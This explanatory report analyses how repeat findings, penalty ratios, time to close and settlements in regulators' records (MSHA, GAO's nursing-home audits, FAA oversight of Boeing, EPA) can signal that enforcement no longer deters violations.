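# Warning signs in oversight records that enforcement has stopped deterring

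## What an oversight record is and when monitoring deters

An oversight record is the data a regulator or auditor keeps on its inspections, the violations it finds, the corrections that follow, and any penalties or settlements. Agencies need these records to manage their caseloads. Auditors and researchers also use them to judge how credible enforcement is, meaning how far inspected organisations believe that an uncorrected violation will bring a sanction that costs more than compliance. Nobody can observe that belief directly, but its loss may show up in the data: the same violations return after correction, fewer of them lead to a penalty, corrections take longer, and cases end in settlements in which the firm admits nothing.

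Interpreting these patterns requires knowing how an entry gets into the record and what would lead a cost-conscious firm to comply. Oversight of AI developers is new, so the examples here come from older fields. Mine safety in the United States is especially useful because the law specifies each step of a case and the regulator documents the data it keeps on nearly every step.

### The life of a finding

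A finding is an inspector's or auditor's recorded conclusion that an organisation did not meet a requirement. In American mining, it is usually a citation. When an inspector from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) believes that a mine operator has broken a safety standard, the mine-safety chapter of the U.S. Code requires the inspector to issue a written citation with reasonable promptness. The citation describes the violation, names the provision and sets a reasonable time for correcting it. Other regulators also ask the organisation for its own plan to correct the problem, but neither a deadline nor a plan is evidence that anyone fixed it.

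That evidence comes from follow-up inspections. If the violation persists, the inspector either extends the deadline or orders everyone out of the affected area, except those needed to correct it and a few others with official or safety duties. The order stands until an inspector determines that the operator has corrected the violation. Such an order is an example of escalation, a move from a request for correction to a stronger measure such as a binding order, a fine or a shutdown. An operator cannot close a citation by declaring the violation fixed. The citation stays in effect until the agency, a review commission or a court modifies, terminates or vacates it.

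Enforcement can escalate sooner at a mine with a history of violations. An operator with a pattern of violations that could contribute significantly to a hazard receives written notice. If an inspector then finds another such violation within 90 days, a withdrawal order follows without further time for correction. The pattern status ends only when an inspection of the entire mine finds no such violations.

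MSHA proposes money penalties through a separate process. Corrected citations and all orders go to its Office of Assessments. Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Procedures for review of citations and orders*, the office bases a proposed penalty on the citation or order and the inspector's evaluation. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for enforcement* gives the operator 30 days to contest the proposal. If the operator doesn't, the penalty becomes final and no court can review it. An operator that doesn't correct a violation in time can face a further penalty. If the operator contests, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission holds a hearing and can affirm, modify or vacate the citation and the penalty. Either side can then go to a federal court of appeals. The parties may also settle, but according to the regulation as J. J. Keller reproduces it, the Commission must approve any compromise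 of a contested penalty.

The data fields in MSHA's *violations Definition File* follow this sequence closely.

| Step | Data it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Event number, start and end dates |
| Written finding | Citation number, date of issue, standard violated, inspector's rating of gravity and negligence |
| Deadline for correction | Original due date, latest due date |
| Verification and closure | Termination date, blank while the citation is open |
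| Escalation | Number of the order that replaced the citation, link to the preceding citation |
| Sanction | Penalty first proposed, amount now due, amount paid |
| Appeal or settlement | Contest indicator, docket number and status, date of any vacated citation |

Several of these fields are informative only in pairs. The gap between the two due dates shows how much extra time an operator received, and the gap between the proposed penalty and the amount now due shows how much the penalty fell.

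Similar labels can mean different things in another agency's record. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects most other American workplaces, publishes an "abatement date" for each violation. OSHA's *Inspection Detail Definitions* defines this as the date by which the employer must correct the violation. An analyst who mistook it for the date of correction would measure how much time inspectors allowed, not how much time employers took. OSHA's violation totals also leave out any violation that a settlement or judicial action deleted.

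### Who audits the regulators

The same record documents the regulator's own performance, and independent auditors use it to assess that performance. An inspector general is an independent auditor inside a US government agency who reports on how well the agency does its work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), 70 federal bodies had one by statute in July 2026. The President nominates half of these inspectors general, subject to Senate confirmation, and the heads of the bodies they audit appoint the rest.

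Most inspectors general work under the Inspector General Act of 1978, which gives them direct access to agency records and the power to subpoena information and documents. The agency head cannot block an audit except, in some cases, on national security grounds. When an inspector general reports a particularly serious or flagrant problem, the agency head must pass the report to Congress unaltered within seven days. Testimony is harder to obtain. *House Report 115-799* accompanied a bill to let inspectors general compel testimony from contractors, grant recipients and former federal employees, who could otherwise refuse to cooperate.

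The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, can start an evaluation on GAO's own initiative and must carry one out when either house or a responsible committee asks. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, if an agency withholds a record, GAO makes a written request and the agency has 20 days to respond. GAO may then report the refusal to the President and Congress, and after another 20 days it can sue. GAO can also subpoena records from people outside government where a law or an agreement gives it access. Exceptions cover foreign intelligence, records that certain statutes protect, and some records whose disclosure the President or the budget director certifies would substantially impair government operations.

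GAO and inspectors general can use these powers to compel evidence, but they cannot fine a mine operator or order MSHA to do so. Their audits end in recommendations. Under the U.S. Code, the head of an agency must respond to a GAO recommendation within 180 days with a written statement of the action taken or planned, but does not have to adopt it. Recommendations can therefore stay open for years, as citations can. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reported over 14,000 open inspector-general recommendations in a public database that users can sort by agency and age.

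The auditors' independence has come under strain. Early in the second Trump administration, the President removed 18 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A court found the removals improper but did not order reinstatement. The Congressional Research Service also cites an early analysis that found some inspectors general issued far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026, as their staffs shrank. A regulator with few criticisms in the audit record for these years may therefore simply have had few audits.

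Outside the United States, the nearest counterparts are national audit offices such as the UK's National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament. The European Court of Auditors does similar work on the European Union's finances.

### When a firm complies

The standard economic account of deterrence is that of Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, who treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

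p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, and U the value the person places on each outcome. For someone indifferent to risk, U is just the amount of money, and the expression reduces to Y − p × f. A firm that ignores a safety rule gains the compliance cost it avoids, so it has reason to comply when p × f is larger than that cost.

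Becker's p is one overall probability, covering everything from discovery to conviction. An oversight record separates finding a violation from punishing it, and it helps to split the probability at the same point. A firm then complies when

detection probability × probability that a finding leads to a sanction × size of the sanction > cost of compliance.

Suppose compliance costs a firm 10, the regulator detects a violation with probability 0.5, and the penalty is 40. If the regulator sanctioned every finding, a violation would cost the firm 20 on average, so the firm complies only if the regulator sanctions more than half of its findings. If it sanctions 60%, the expected penalty is 12 and compliance is cheaper. If it sanctions 20%, the expected penalty is 4 and the firm saves 6 by violating, even though the number of inspections is the same. More inspections alone would not deter the firm,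 because the expected penalty would reach only 8 even if the regulator detected every violation. The regulator would have to raise the penalty above 100 or again sanction more than half of its findings.

The effect on published statistics is easier to see with many firms. Suppose there are 100, with compliance costs spread evenly between 0 and 20. When the expected penalty is 12, 40 firms violate and 60 comply. The regulator detects 20 of the violators and sanctions 12. If the expected penalty falls to 4, only 20 firms comply, and the regulator detects 40 of the 80 violators and sanctions 8. Its annual report would show as many inspections as before and twice as many findings, which looks like vigorous enforcement even though compliance has fallen by two-thirds.

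The condition is a simplification. A firm acts on its own estimate of these probabilities, which may lag behind what the regulator is doing. A firm that dislikes risk will also comply at a lower expected penalty than one that does not. Raising the penalty can lower the chance that it is imposed, because, as Becker notes, judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe.

Experimental evidence suggests that inspections alone can achieve little. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. Compliance rose only slightly, even though these plants were, according to the 2014 version of the study, more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution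 standards.

Duflo and colleagues attributed this to poor targeting. The extra inspections were assigned to plants at random and found fewer extreme polluters than inspections of plants that inspectors chose themselves. The researchers also estimated that the costs of regulation fell largely on extreme polluters. For an ordinary violator, therefore, a citation carried little expected cost, and a greater chance of receiving one was not much of a threat. The experiment shows that inspections and citations can double with little improvement in compliance, but it does not show what happens when a regulator stops punishing violations it used to punish.

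According to the Congressional Research Service, some observers make a related criticism of inspectors general, that their reviews focus on compliance and outputs at the expense of results. One watchdog group makes the same complaint about the figures inspectors general must publish by law, such as the dollar value of disallowed costs.

### The four indicators

Activity counts leave out what happens after a finding. Four indicators are meant to capture this, and each relates to a different part of the condition for deterrence.

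- Repeat findings are findings that match an earlier one at the same organisation, after the earlier one was reported or declared corrected; a high share suggests that the whole expected penalty has dropped below the cost of compliance.
- The penalty ratio is sanctions imposed divided by violations found over the same period; counted in cases it reflects the probability that a finding leads to a sanction, and counted in money it reflects the size of the sanction as well.
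- Time to close is the time from issuing a finding to the regulator's verification that the organisation has corrected it; it reflects the probability of a sanction, because firms can afford delay where delay rarely brings escalation.
- Settlements without admission are agreements that end a case while the accused neither admits nor denies the violation; their share of all cases reflects the size of the sanction, because an admission can cost a firm more than the payment does, for instance in later lawsuits.

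None of the four reflects the probability of detection, since each starts from violations the regulator already knows about. In the single-firm example, suppose the regulator still sanctions 60% of the violations it finds but cuts inspections until it detects a quarter of all violations instead of half. The expected penalty drops from 12 to 6 and the firm stops complying, but the penalty ratio stays at 0.6.

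## Repeat findings

Repeat findings depend more on the inspected organisation's behaviour than the penalty ratio and settlement terms do, because those depend largely on the regulator's choices. Auditors of American nursing homes, mines and aircraft factories have all looked for repeat findings. Their results depend heavily on the method used to match one finding with another and on how much time each organisation had to commit another violation.

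### When two findings count as the same

The repeat rate is usually the share of findings in a period that match an earlier finding. Some auditors instead report the share of organisations with at least one repeat. Both measures need a rule for deciding which findings match, and the choice of rule can greatly change the result. In an invented example, a manufacturer with two plants receives five findings, all for breaking the same requirement on machine guards.

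| Finding | Issued | Plant | Cause | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January, year 1 | North | Missing parts | March, year 1 |
| 2 | February, year 1 | North | Missing parts | April, year 1 |
| 3 | September, year 1 | South | Missing parts | October, year 1 |
| 4 | November, year 1 | North | Untrained staff | December, year 1 |
| 5 | June, year 4 | North | Missing parts | August, year 4 |

An analyst who asks only whether the company has broken this rule before will count four repeats. Each further condition removes one.

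| Condition added | Repeats | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, anywhere in the company | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 80% |
| Same plant | 2, 4, 5 | 60% |
| Same cause | 2, 5 | 40% |
| Earlier finding closed first | 5 | 20% |
| Earlier finding less than two years old | None | 0% |

The company behaves the same way in every row. If the analyst counts organisations instead of findings, the company is a repeat offender in the first four rows and has a clean record in the last.

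Matching on cause makes a repeat more informative, because a machine guard that goes missing again for the same reason suggests that the first correction failed. But it only works if somebody investigated the cause and wrote it down. Matching on site isolates a badly run plant, but it hides a company that repeats one plant's mistakes at another. The number of matches also depends on how the rulebook is worded. Almost any two findings in a factory will match under a broad duty to maintain a quality system, while very few will match if the rulebook has a separate clause for each type of guard.

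Counting a finding as a repeat only if the earlier one was closed prevents an analyst from counting one continuing violation twice, but it also leaves out organisations that never corrected the original violation. A published repeat rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the publisher states whether the earlier finding had to be closed.

A longer look-back window can raise the repeat rate but never lower it, and regulators choose different windows. According to GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007), California could triple a state fine if a home repeated a violation within 12 months, while Michigan looked back 24 months or two standard inspection cycles when it set a new penalty. The available records also limit how far back a window can extend. The federal agency responsible for nursing homes replaced its system for tracking sanctions in October 2004 and did not intend to load the older records.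 A search for repeat sanctions in the new system alone would have found almost none at first, then an apparent rise as the history accumulated.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft manufacturers, requires its inspectors to consider whether two violations are similar in the regulation broken, the location or system, the cause, and the corrective action taken the first time (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, 2024). The last criterion is unusual, and it is useful because the regulator has a reason not to accept a correction that has already failed once.

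### Nursing homes that kept lapsing

GAO applied the idea to nursing homes. In 1998 and 1999 it had described a "yo-yo" pattern, in which homes corrected their problems during a grace period, escaped the sanction and then lapsed again. In response, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two main public health insurance programmes and sets standards for the homes they pay, required immediate sanctions for homes that repeatedly harmed residents. To see whether this had worked, GAO tracked 63 of the 74 homes in its March 1999 report from fiscal year 2000 to 2005. The homes were in California, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. GAO had originally chosen them for their bad records, so they do not represent nursing homes in general.

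The auditors measured each period of noncompliance from the inspection that found a problem to the date the home was back in compliance, so each new period followed a correction. Of the 63 homes, 31 (49%) went in and out of compliance more than once, even after sanctions had taken effect. Nineteen did so at least four times, including eight that did so at least seven times. Nineteen homes, not necessarily the same ones, were cited for harm in every one of their periods of noncompliance. Homes that returned to compliance stayed there for a median of 133 days, and in about 28% of cases they lapsed within 60 days. State officials told GAO that the improvements sanctions produced might last about six months.

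Michigan's regulators, who had a home with nine periods of noncompliance, objected to this way of counting. They argued that a home with a standard inspection every year can easily have five periods in five years, and that a troubled home will have more because it receives extra inspections. This is a fair criticism of counting periods, since a deficiency that had not yet harmed anyone was enough to start one. But it does not explain why inspectors cited this home for actual harm or worse in all nine. Nationally, about 28% of homes received such a citation in fiscal year 2000 and about 17% in 2005. Even at the higher rate, if each year's result were independent, only about two homes in a thousand would be cited for harm five years running. Complaint investigations, which follow up specific allegations, would raise those odds, but the home was clearly not ordinary. CMS sanctioned it in every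 period, but the fines showed no upward trend: a single fine of $10,000 in the third period, $350 a day in the sixth and $750 a day in the ninth.

GAO also examined the immediate-sanctions policy itself, but the summary of its report is misleading. Inspectors cited 47 of the 63 homes a total of 444 times for deficiencies that harmed residents or put them in immediate jeopardy. The summary compares this with 69 "instances of immediate sanctions", but the detailed analysis shows that 69 is the number of times homes met the criteria for an immediate sanction. These cases arose at 27 homes. GAO found no record that CMS imposed any sanction in 15 of these cases; the other 54 did lead to one. The summary also describes the 15 as about 22% of homes, when they are 22% of cases. GAO's main evidence that the policy did not deter is that 18 of the 27 homes met the criteria more than once.

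CMS had to sanction a nursing home immediately when inspectors cited it for actual harm or worse on successive inspections, including complaint investigations between the routine ones. Officials called this a "double G", after the code for an isolated case of actual harm. The policy matched citations by severity alone, so the two could concern different requirements. Two further conditions narrowed the policy's scope considerably.

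One condition for an immediate sanction was that the home had to return to compliance between the two citations. GAO describes a Pennsylvania home where seven inspections in nine months of 2000 each found actual harm, with 19 such deficiencies in total. Only two pairs of inspections triggered an immediate sanction. Inspectors found harm in March and again in April, but the April citation did not count as a second offence because the home had not yet corrected the March deficiencies. The home corrected its deficiencies after April, so when inspectors found harm again in July, the March and July inspections formed a qualifying pair. The condition therefore exposed a home to an immediate sanction if it fixed its problems and relapsed, but not if it left them unfixed. CMS officials defended the condition, saying it gave homes a chance to correct deficiencies and that without it a home might be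 caught in an endless series of double Gs (paired citations for actual harm).

The other condition was that a standard inspection that found no harm cancelled any earlier finding of harm. At a Michigan home, a complaint investigation found actual harm in January 2000, the standard inspection in February found none, and another complaint investigation found harm in November. Because of the February result, the November finding counted as a first offence. CMS reasoned that standard inspections are comprehensive and regular. But inspectors sometimes miss or understate serious deficiencies, and one poor inspection was enough to cancel a home's earlier findings.

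GAO also found a third weakness, that the policy treated one instance of harm much like several. This affected the size of the sanction more than whether it applied. After an inspection found a single case of harm, one Michigan home received a fine of $350 a day and a stop on payments for new residents. After another inspection found six deficiencies at the level of harm or worse, the home received the same stop on payments and a lower fine of $200 a day.

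The matching rule greatly affects the measure. All 444 citations went to 47 homes, so 397 citations (89%) were not the home's first within the six years. Under the CMS rule there were 69 repeats. Part of this gap reflects a difference in units, because one inspection can produce several citations. But part of it arises because the rule excluded homes that had not yet corrected their last serious deficiency, and these are the homes that are most important for a warning sign to identify.

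Some other repeat findings were missed because of how states kept records. California usually investigated complaints under state law and recorded the results differently from federal deficiencies. Its ten homes accounted for 9% of the harm citations and 4% of the double Gs, compared with 35% and 52% for Michigan's 16 homes. A CMS official told GAO that more California homes would have qualified if the state had used the federal procedure for complaints.

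Sanctions did not stop the cycling, which fits the condition for deterrence that a more probable sanction achieves little if it is small. The share of fines that took effect at these homes rose from 32% in the late 1990s to 86% in fiscal years 2003 to 2005. But the median daily fine for deficiencies short of immediate jeopardy fell from $500 in the first half of the study period to $350 in the second, against a maximum of $3,000. Homes that appealed did not have to pay until the appeal ended. One CMS official said that some homes considered fines a "cost of doing business".

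CMS rarely carried out the heavier sanctions. It could stop payments for new residents after 15 days' notice, but in 64% of cases it gave homes three months to correct their problems first. It could also expel a home from both insurance programmes. In the three states where GAO could separate the types of expulsion, CMS announced 118 mandatory expulsions and carried out none, because homes corrected their deficiencies in time or CMS extended the deadline. Across all four states, it expelled two homes for poor quality. Officials worried about the trauma of moving frail residents and about whether other homes were available nearby. Homes could reasonably conclude that they would never face the most severe penalty, however often they lapsed.

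GAO looked at homes with entrenched problems and had no comparison group, so its findings don't show what the homes would have done without sanctions. CMS had already commissioned a better-designed study to compare sanctioned homes with unsanctioned homes that had similar deficiencies.

### Fines and repeat violations in mines

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine Operations* (2019) offers a rough comparison of mine operators who paid their penalties and those who did not, using Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) records from 2000 to 2017. Auditors identified 15,954 operators with severe violations, meaning violations that involved recklessness or high negligence or that were reasonably likely to cause serious injury. Of these operators, 11,983 had paid their penalties (at least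 99.9% paid and less than $1,000 outstanding) and 3,971 had not. Severe violations recurred among 73% of those who paid and 77% of those who did not. The auditors concluded that penalties did not appear to deter operators once MSHA had penalised them.

The audit gives no rule for matching violations by standard, cause or mine. An operator that neglected roof supports in 2001 and electrical wiring at a different mine in 2016 would apparently count as a repeater. With so loose a match, 18 years is long enough for most operators to repeat, whatever the penalties do. A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose that an operator commits severe violations at random, at a constant average rate, and let m be the expected number over the whole period. The probability of two or more is

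1 − (1 + m) × e^(−m)

At 0.2 severe violations a year, or one every five years, m is 3.6 over 18 years and the probability is 87%. The audit included only operators that already had at least one severe violation, which raises the figure. The probability of a second violation, given that there was a first, is

1 − m / (e^m − 1)

which comes to 90%. If the same operator had been in business for only three years, it would be 27%.

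The audit's 73% and 77% are both below 90%, but that doesn't show that fines worked, because the rate of 0.2 is an assumption. One severe violation every eight years or so would produce 73%. A percentage measured over 18 years also barely changes even when penalties have a strong effect. If an operator's first penalty halved its rate from 0.2 to 0.1 violations a year, it would still have an 82% chance of another severe violation over the next 17 years, compared with 97% if the penalty had no effect. Over the next two years, the chance would be 18% with the effect and 33% without it. An analyst who followed each operator for a short, fixed time after its penalty, and left out operators that closed in the meantime, would have a much better chance of detecting deterrence.

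Time in business also affects the comparison between the two groups. An operator that goes bankrupt or sells its mine may leave fines unpaid and have fewer years in which to violate again. If the operators who paid had all been active for 18 years and the others for nine, the audit's percentages would correspond to about 0.12 severe violations a year for those who paid and 0.27 for those who didn't, more than twice as many. Size could have the opposite effect, because an operator with hundreds of penalties is more likely to leave $1,000 unpaid and to violate again. The audit reports no adjustment for either factor.

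Even without these flaws, the comparison would not answer the auditors' question, because both groups had received penalties and differed in whether the government collected the money. MSHA did this well, collecting about 90% of the more than $1 billion it assessed, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. Testing whether penalties deter would require comparing operators that received a penalty with similar operators that received a smaller one or none. The comparison also leaves out operators that the threat of a fine had kept from committing any severe violation, since they would not be among the 15,954.

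The auditors also found no correlation between the share of penalties an operator had paid and its average number of fatal or permanently disabling accidents. To their surprise, operators that had paid more than 99% but less than 100% of their penalties had the highest average. Size probably explains this. A large company with thousands of penalties will usually have a few outstanding, and it employs more people who can be hurt.

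The public broadcaster NPR, whose 2014 investigation had prompted the audit, objected to its methods in MPR News' *Mines no safer despite $1 billion in fines, federal audit says*. The auditors had used raw accident counts, while MSHA normally uses injuries relative to hours worked. They had studied mining companies instead of individual mines and had not said whether the accidents and violations occurred while fines were overdue. NPR had counted only the periods in which a mine was delinquent and found injury rates 50% higher at mines that persistently ignored their penalties than at mines that paid. Wes Addington, a lawyer who directs the Appalachian Citizens Law Center, added that coal mining is much more dangerous than other mining and that combining the two skewed the data.

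NPR was defending its own work, but its criticism of the raw counts is correct, and the auditors noted that their chart of accidents did not show a rate. NPR's figures do not establish that collecting the fines would have made the mines safer, because a company that is short of money may both leave its fines unpaid and neglect its equipment. The 50% higher injury rate at delinquent mines is still a good reason for MSHA to inspect those mines more closely.

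Matching records by operator loses a mine's history when the mine is sold, and matching by mine loses an operator's history when it opens a new mine. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General told NPR that it had focused on operators because they are responsible for miners' safety and for the penalties. The office described an operator that owed $34,000 in fines, had paid nothing since July 2015 and was still able to start a new mine in May 2017. It also reported that 46% of the 22,526 mines that had changed ownership had violations, compared with 26% of the 63,895 that had not changed ownership. Mines that change hands may have been open for longer, so the difference could be another effect of exposure time. An analyst can limit the problem by matching records by mine, operator and corporate owner, which MSHA calls the controller.

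The audit was right on the narrower point that MSHA had never measured whether its penalties changed how operators behave. Agency officials said they could not separate the effect of fines from the effects of their other safety programmes. The agency had also issued no notice since 2014 under its pattern-of-violations power, which exists for repeat offenders.

### Boeing and the missing means of matching

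MSHA publishes the standard, the mine and the operator for each violation, so outsiders can argue about repeat violations in mines. The FAA had a stricter rule for matching violations in its oversight of Boeing than any the mine auditors used, but it had no practical way to apply that rule.

Over fiscal years 2021 to 2023, the FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing's suppliers and of the plants that build the 737 and 787, though its policy required only 54. It also handled nearly 1,100 cases of noncompliance involving Boeing. FAA guidance told inspectors to escalate any repeat noncompliance to administrative or legal enforcement, instead of the milder "compliance action" they normally used. But the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the case-management system could not readily identify repeats. Inspectors could enter the regulation, location, cause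 and correction for each case, but they could not search for earlier cases with similar characteristics, and much of the information was in attached documents. They relied on what they knew of earlier cases, so whether Boeing faced a stronger measure for a repeat could depend on which inspector handled it.

Some of the information needed to identify repeat findings never existed because of how inspectors classified findings. They had to label each finding isolated or systemic, under definitions that the auditors called vague and circular. In February 2023 an inspector recorded five problems with the handling and storage of parts in a single audit and labelled all five isolated. As a result, the FAA did not require Boeing to determine their root causes, and nobody could later match them by cause. At the 737 plant, inspectors labelled only 3 of 107 findings on inspection and testing systemic.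 They labelled one finding isolated even though it concerned faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft it built there.

When Boeing did report causes, the FAA did not always notice that they were the same. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported that, on at least three occasions, the FAA accepted an identical explanation for repeated problems at one supplier: "mindset institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset". The corrective actions the FAA approved addressed inspection processes but not the supplier's culture. Problems with tool control and with debris left in aircraft also recurred, while inspectors let Boeing correct each instance separately.

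An analyst calculating a repeat rate also has to decide whether to include violations that the company reports itself. Boeing disclosed about 63% of the cases voluntarily, and the FAA waives penalties for disclosures that meet its conditions, which include a fix that prevents recurrence. Between August 2019 and July 2023, Boeing and its suppliers filed 37 such disclosures about excessive gaps between sections of the 787 fuselage and other manufacturing defects. Counting only inspectors' findings would miss these, but if self-reports are included, a company that reports its problems more honestly will appear to have more repeats.

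The FAA also could not calculate how often its audits found violations. Its audit database recorded a manufacturing process only if an inspector found something wrong with it, so the FAA had no count of processes that had passed. Final assembly of the two aircraft involves more than 6,800 processes. Inspectors chose what to audit partly from their own experience and worked mostly on weekday first shifts. Over 45% of findings concerned two of the 15 elements of Boeing's quality system, which may be because the same failures kept recurring or because inspectors kept looking in the same places.

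Without reliable figures, officials could misjudge whether quality was improving or getting worse. In August 2023 an FAA official proposed letting Boeing's own staff again certify new 737s and 787s as airworthy, a power the FAA had withdrawn, and cited a steady improvement in quality. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General ran a regression on the official's 737 data and found that the average number of problems per final inspection had been rising by 0.091 a month since December 2020, an increase of nearly three problems per aircraft. In January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 in flight.

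The FAA then sent about 35 people to audit 737 production at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems for six weeks. *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a hearing memo by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, made the results public. The FAA alleged 97 violations by Boeing and 21 by Spirit. The staff argued that several were part of a long series. In 2013 the FAA had proposed a $2.75 million fine over defective fasteners on the 777. In 2021 Boeing had agreed to pay at least $17 million, partly for installing nonconforming wing components on 178 aircraft of the 737 MAX family. In 2024 the auditors found that Boeing had no adequate process for controlling scrapped parts in two storage areas at its 737 factory.

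These three findings count as repeats if the test is whether they fall under the same broad requirement at the same company, since all three concern the duty to keep defective parts off aircraft. They fit the FAA's criteria less well, because the aircraft and the stage of production differ and the staff did not establish a common cause.

The memo describes a closer match involving quality inspections. Between 2017 and 2021, the FAA rejected several attempts by Boeing to let unauthorised employees perform them. Boeing took corrective action, and the FAA considered the matter resolved. The 2024 audit then found a Boeing procedure that allowed unspecified "separate functions" to collect inspection data in place of authorised personnel. Boeing reworded the procedure in June 2024, and the FAA approved a version that lets authorised inspectors rely on data collected by mechanics and others. The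 Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations staff doubted that the new wording addressed the FAA's original concern. If they were right, the FAA approved a correction that left the practice in place, and under a repeat-finding rate that requires closure, the problem would count as fixed until an inspector happened to find it again.

The FAA accepted all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations. It aimed to clarify its definitions of isolated and systemic findings by March 2026, and to assess its case-management system and make any changes needed to identify repeats by September 2027. FAA (2026) announced in July, before the second of those dates, that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Since September 2025, the company and the agency had issued them in alternate weeks. The agency cited eight months of data showing consistent production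 quality. Consistent quality in finished aircraft is relevant, but it does not show whether violations that Boeing had declared corrected were returning on the production line.

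## Penalties in proportion to violations

A repeat finding shows that an organisation broke a rule again, but not how severely it was penalised the first time. The penalty ratio measures that severity by comparing sanctions with violations. Regulators tend to publicise their sanctions, but a usable count of violations is harder to find. Many disputes about whether an agency has become too lenient are about what to use in place of that count.

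### Five versions of the ratio

An analyst can calculate the ratio of penalties to violations in at least five ways. The examples below use an invented regulator that finds 200 violations in a year, imposes fines totaling $500,000 for 50 of them, and collects $400,000. The law allows up to $2 million in fines for those 50 violations. Ten violations are serious enough to qualify for a shutdown, and the regulator orders one.

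| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions per violation | Sanctions imposed ÷ violations found | 50 ÷ 200 = 25% |
| Money per violation | Penalties assessed ÷ violations found | $500,000 ÷ 200 = $2,500 |
| Share of the legal maximum | Penalties assessed ÷ most the law allowed in those cases | $500,000 ÷ $2 million = 25% |
| Share collected | Penalties collected ÷ penalties assessed | $400,000 ÷ $500,000 = 80% |
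| Use of the strongest sanction | Times imposed ÷ cases that qualified | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% |

Together they give the average cost of a violation that the regulator has detected:

share sanctioned × average penalty × share collected = 25% × $10,000 × 80% = $2,000

Multiplying this by the probability of detection gives the expected penalty in the deterrence condition.

Each measure can mislead on its own. Sanctions per violation counts a $100 fine the same as a $100 million fine, while one enormous case can raise money per violation. The share of the legal maximum depends on the mix of violations, because legislators set the maximum for the worst ones. The median fine of $350 a day at GAO's problem nursing homes was 12% of the $3,000 limit, but few of those deficiencies may have deserved $3,000. A high share collected, such as MSHA's 90%, doesn't show that the penalties were large enough to deter.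 The strongest sanction should be rare if milder ones work, so a low count is worrying only if it is low relative to the number of cases that qualified.

### Why total fines are a poor guide

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces federal pollution law, announces its total penalties every year, but these totals reveal little about enforcement because a few very large cases dominate them. According to figures in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Compliance Monitoring Activities, Enforcement Actions, and Enforcement Results Generally Declined* (2020), penalties averaged $855 million a year in 2018 dollars over fiscal years 2007 to 2018, but the median year's total was $160 million. Only about one in a thousand cases with a penalty reached $10 million or more, yet those cases supplied 88% of the money. The two highest totals came in 2016 and 2017, when courts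 penalised BP over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen over its cars' emissions. BP's penalty came six years after the spill, so it was hardly a measure of enforcement in 2016.

Total penalties can rise even when fewer cases end in a penalty. They rose from $69 million in 2018 to $354 million in 2019, an increase of more than 400%. But 73% of the 2019 total came from a single case against Fiat Chrysler, and the number of concluded cases with any penalty fell by 12%.

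What an agency counts as a penalty also matters. In a 2018 settlement, MarkWest Energy Partners agreed to spend an estimated $2.6 million on equipment to cut its emissions, $2.4 million on additional environmental projects and $610,000 on a civil penalty. Under the deterrence condition, the equipment isn't a sanction, because a company that installs what the law already required is paying the cost of compliance late. It may even have gained from the delay, which is why the EPA can take that gain into account when it sets a penalty. The additional projects went beyond what the law required, so an analyst could reasonably count them, which would raise MarkWest's penalty from $610,000 to about $3 million.

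### Where the EPA's penalties went

The number of cases with a penalty is a better numerator, and it fell by 53% between 2007 and 2018. The auditors also counted inspections, cases opened and cases concluded, so it is possible to trace the stage at which the decline occurred. The number of penalties is the product of four quantities:

inspections × cases opened per inspection × cases concluded per case opened × share of concluded cases with a penalty

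| | 2007 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,046 | 10,687 | −33% |
| Cases opened | 3,784 | 1,829 | −52% |
| Cases concluded | 3,714 | 1,819 | −51% |
| Cases concluded with a penalty | 2,300 | 1,089 | −53% |
| Cases opened per 100 inspections | 23.6 | 17.1 | −27% |
| Cases concluded per 100 opened | 98.2 | 99.5 | +1% |
| Penalties per 100 cases concluded | 61.9 | 59.9 | −3% |

Almost all of the decline in penalties came before the EPA opened a case. On a logarithmic scale, which makes the contributions add up, fewer inspections account for 54% of the decline and fewer cases per inspection for 43%. (Cases per inspection fell by 27% based on the full counts, or 28% based on the auditors' rounded percentages.) About 60% of concluded cases carried a penalty in both years, so an analyst who looked only at that share would have missed the decline.

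How much of the loss came from fewer inspections, and how much from fewer cases per inspection, depends heavily on the starting year. In 2007 the EPA opened 24 cases for every 100 inspections. In 2008 it carried out about 4,000 more inspections and opened 19 cases per 100. The rate fell to 13 in 2013 and recovered to 17 by 2018. Measured from 2008, cases per inspection fell by 8%, and the drop in inspections explains more than 90% of the lost penalties. The loss came early in the process whichever year is used, but the evidence that the EPA became less willing to act on what its inspectors found rests largely on 2007, which was an unusual year.

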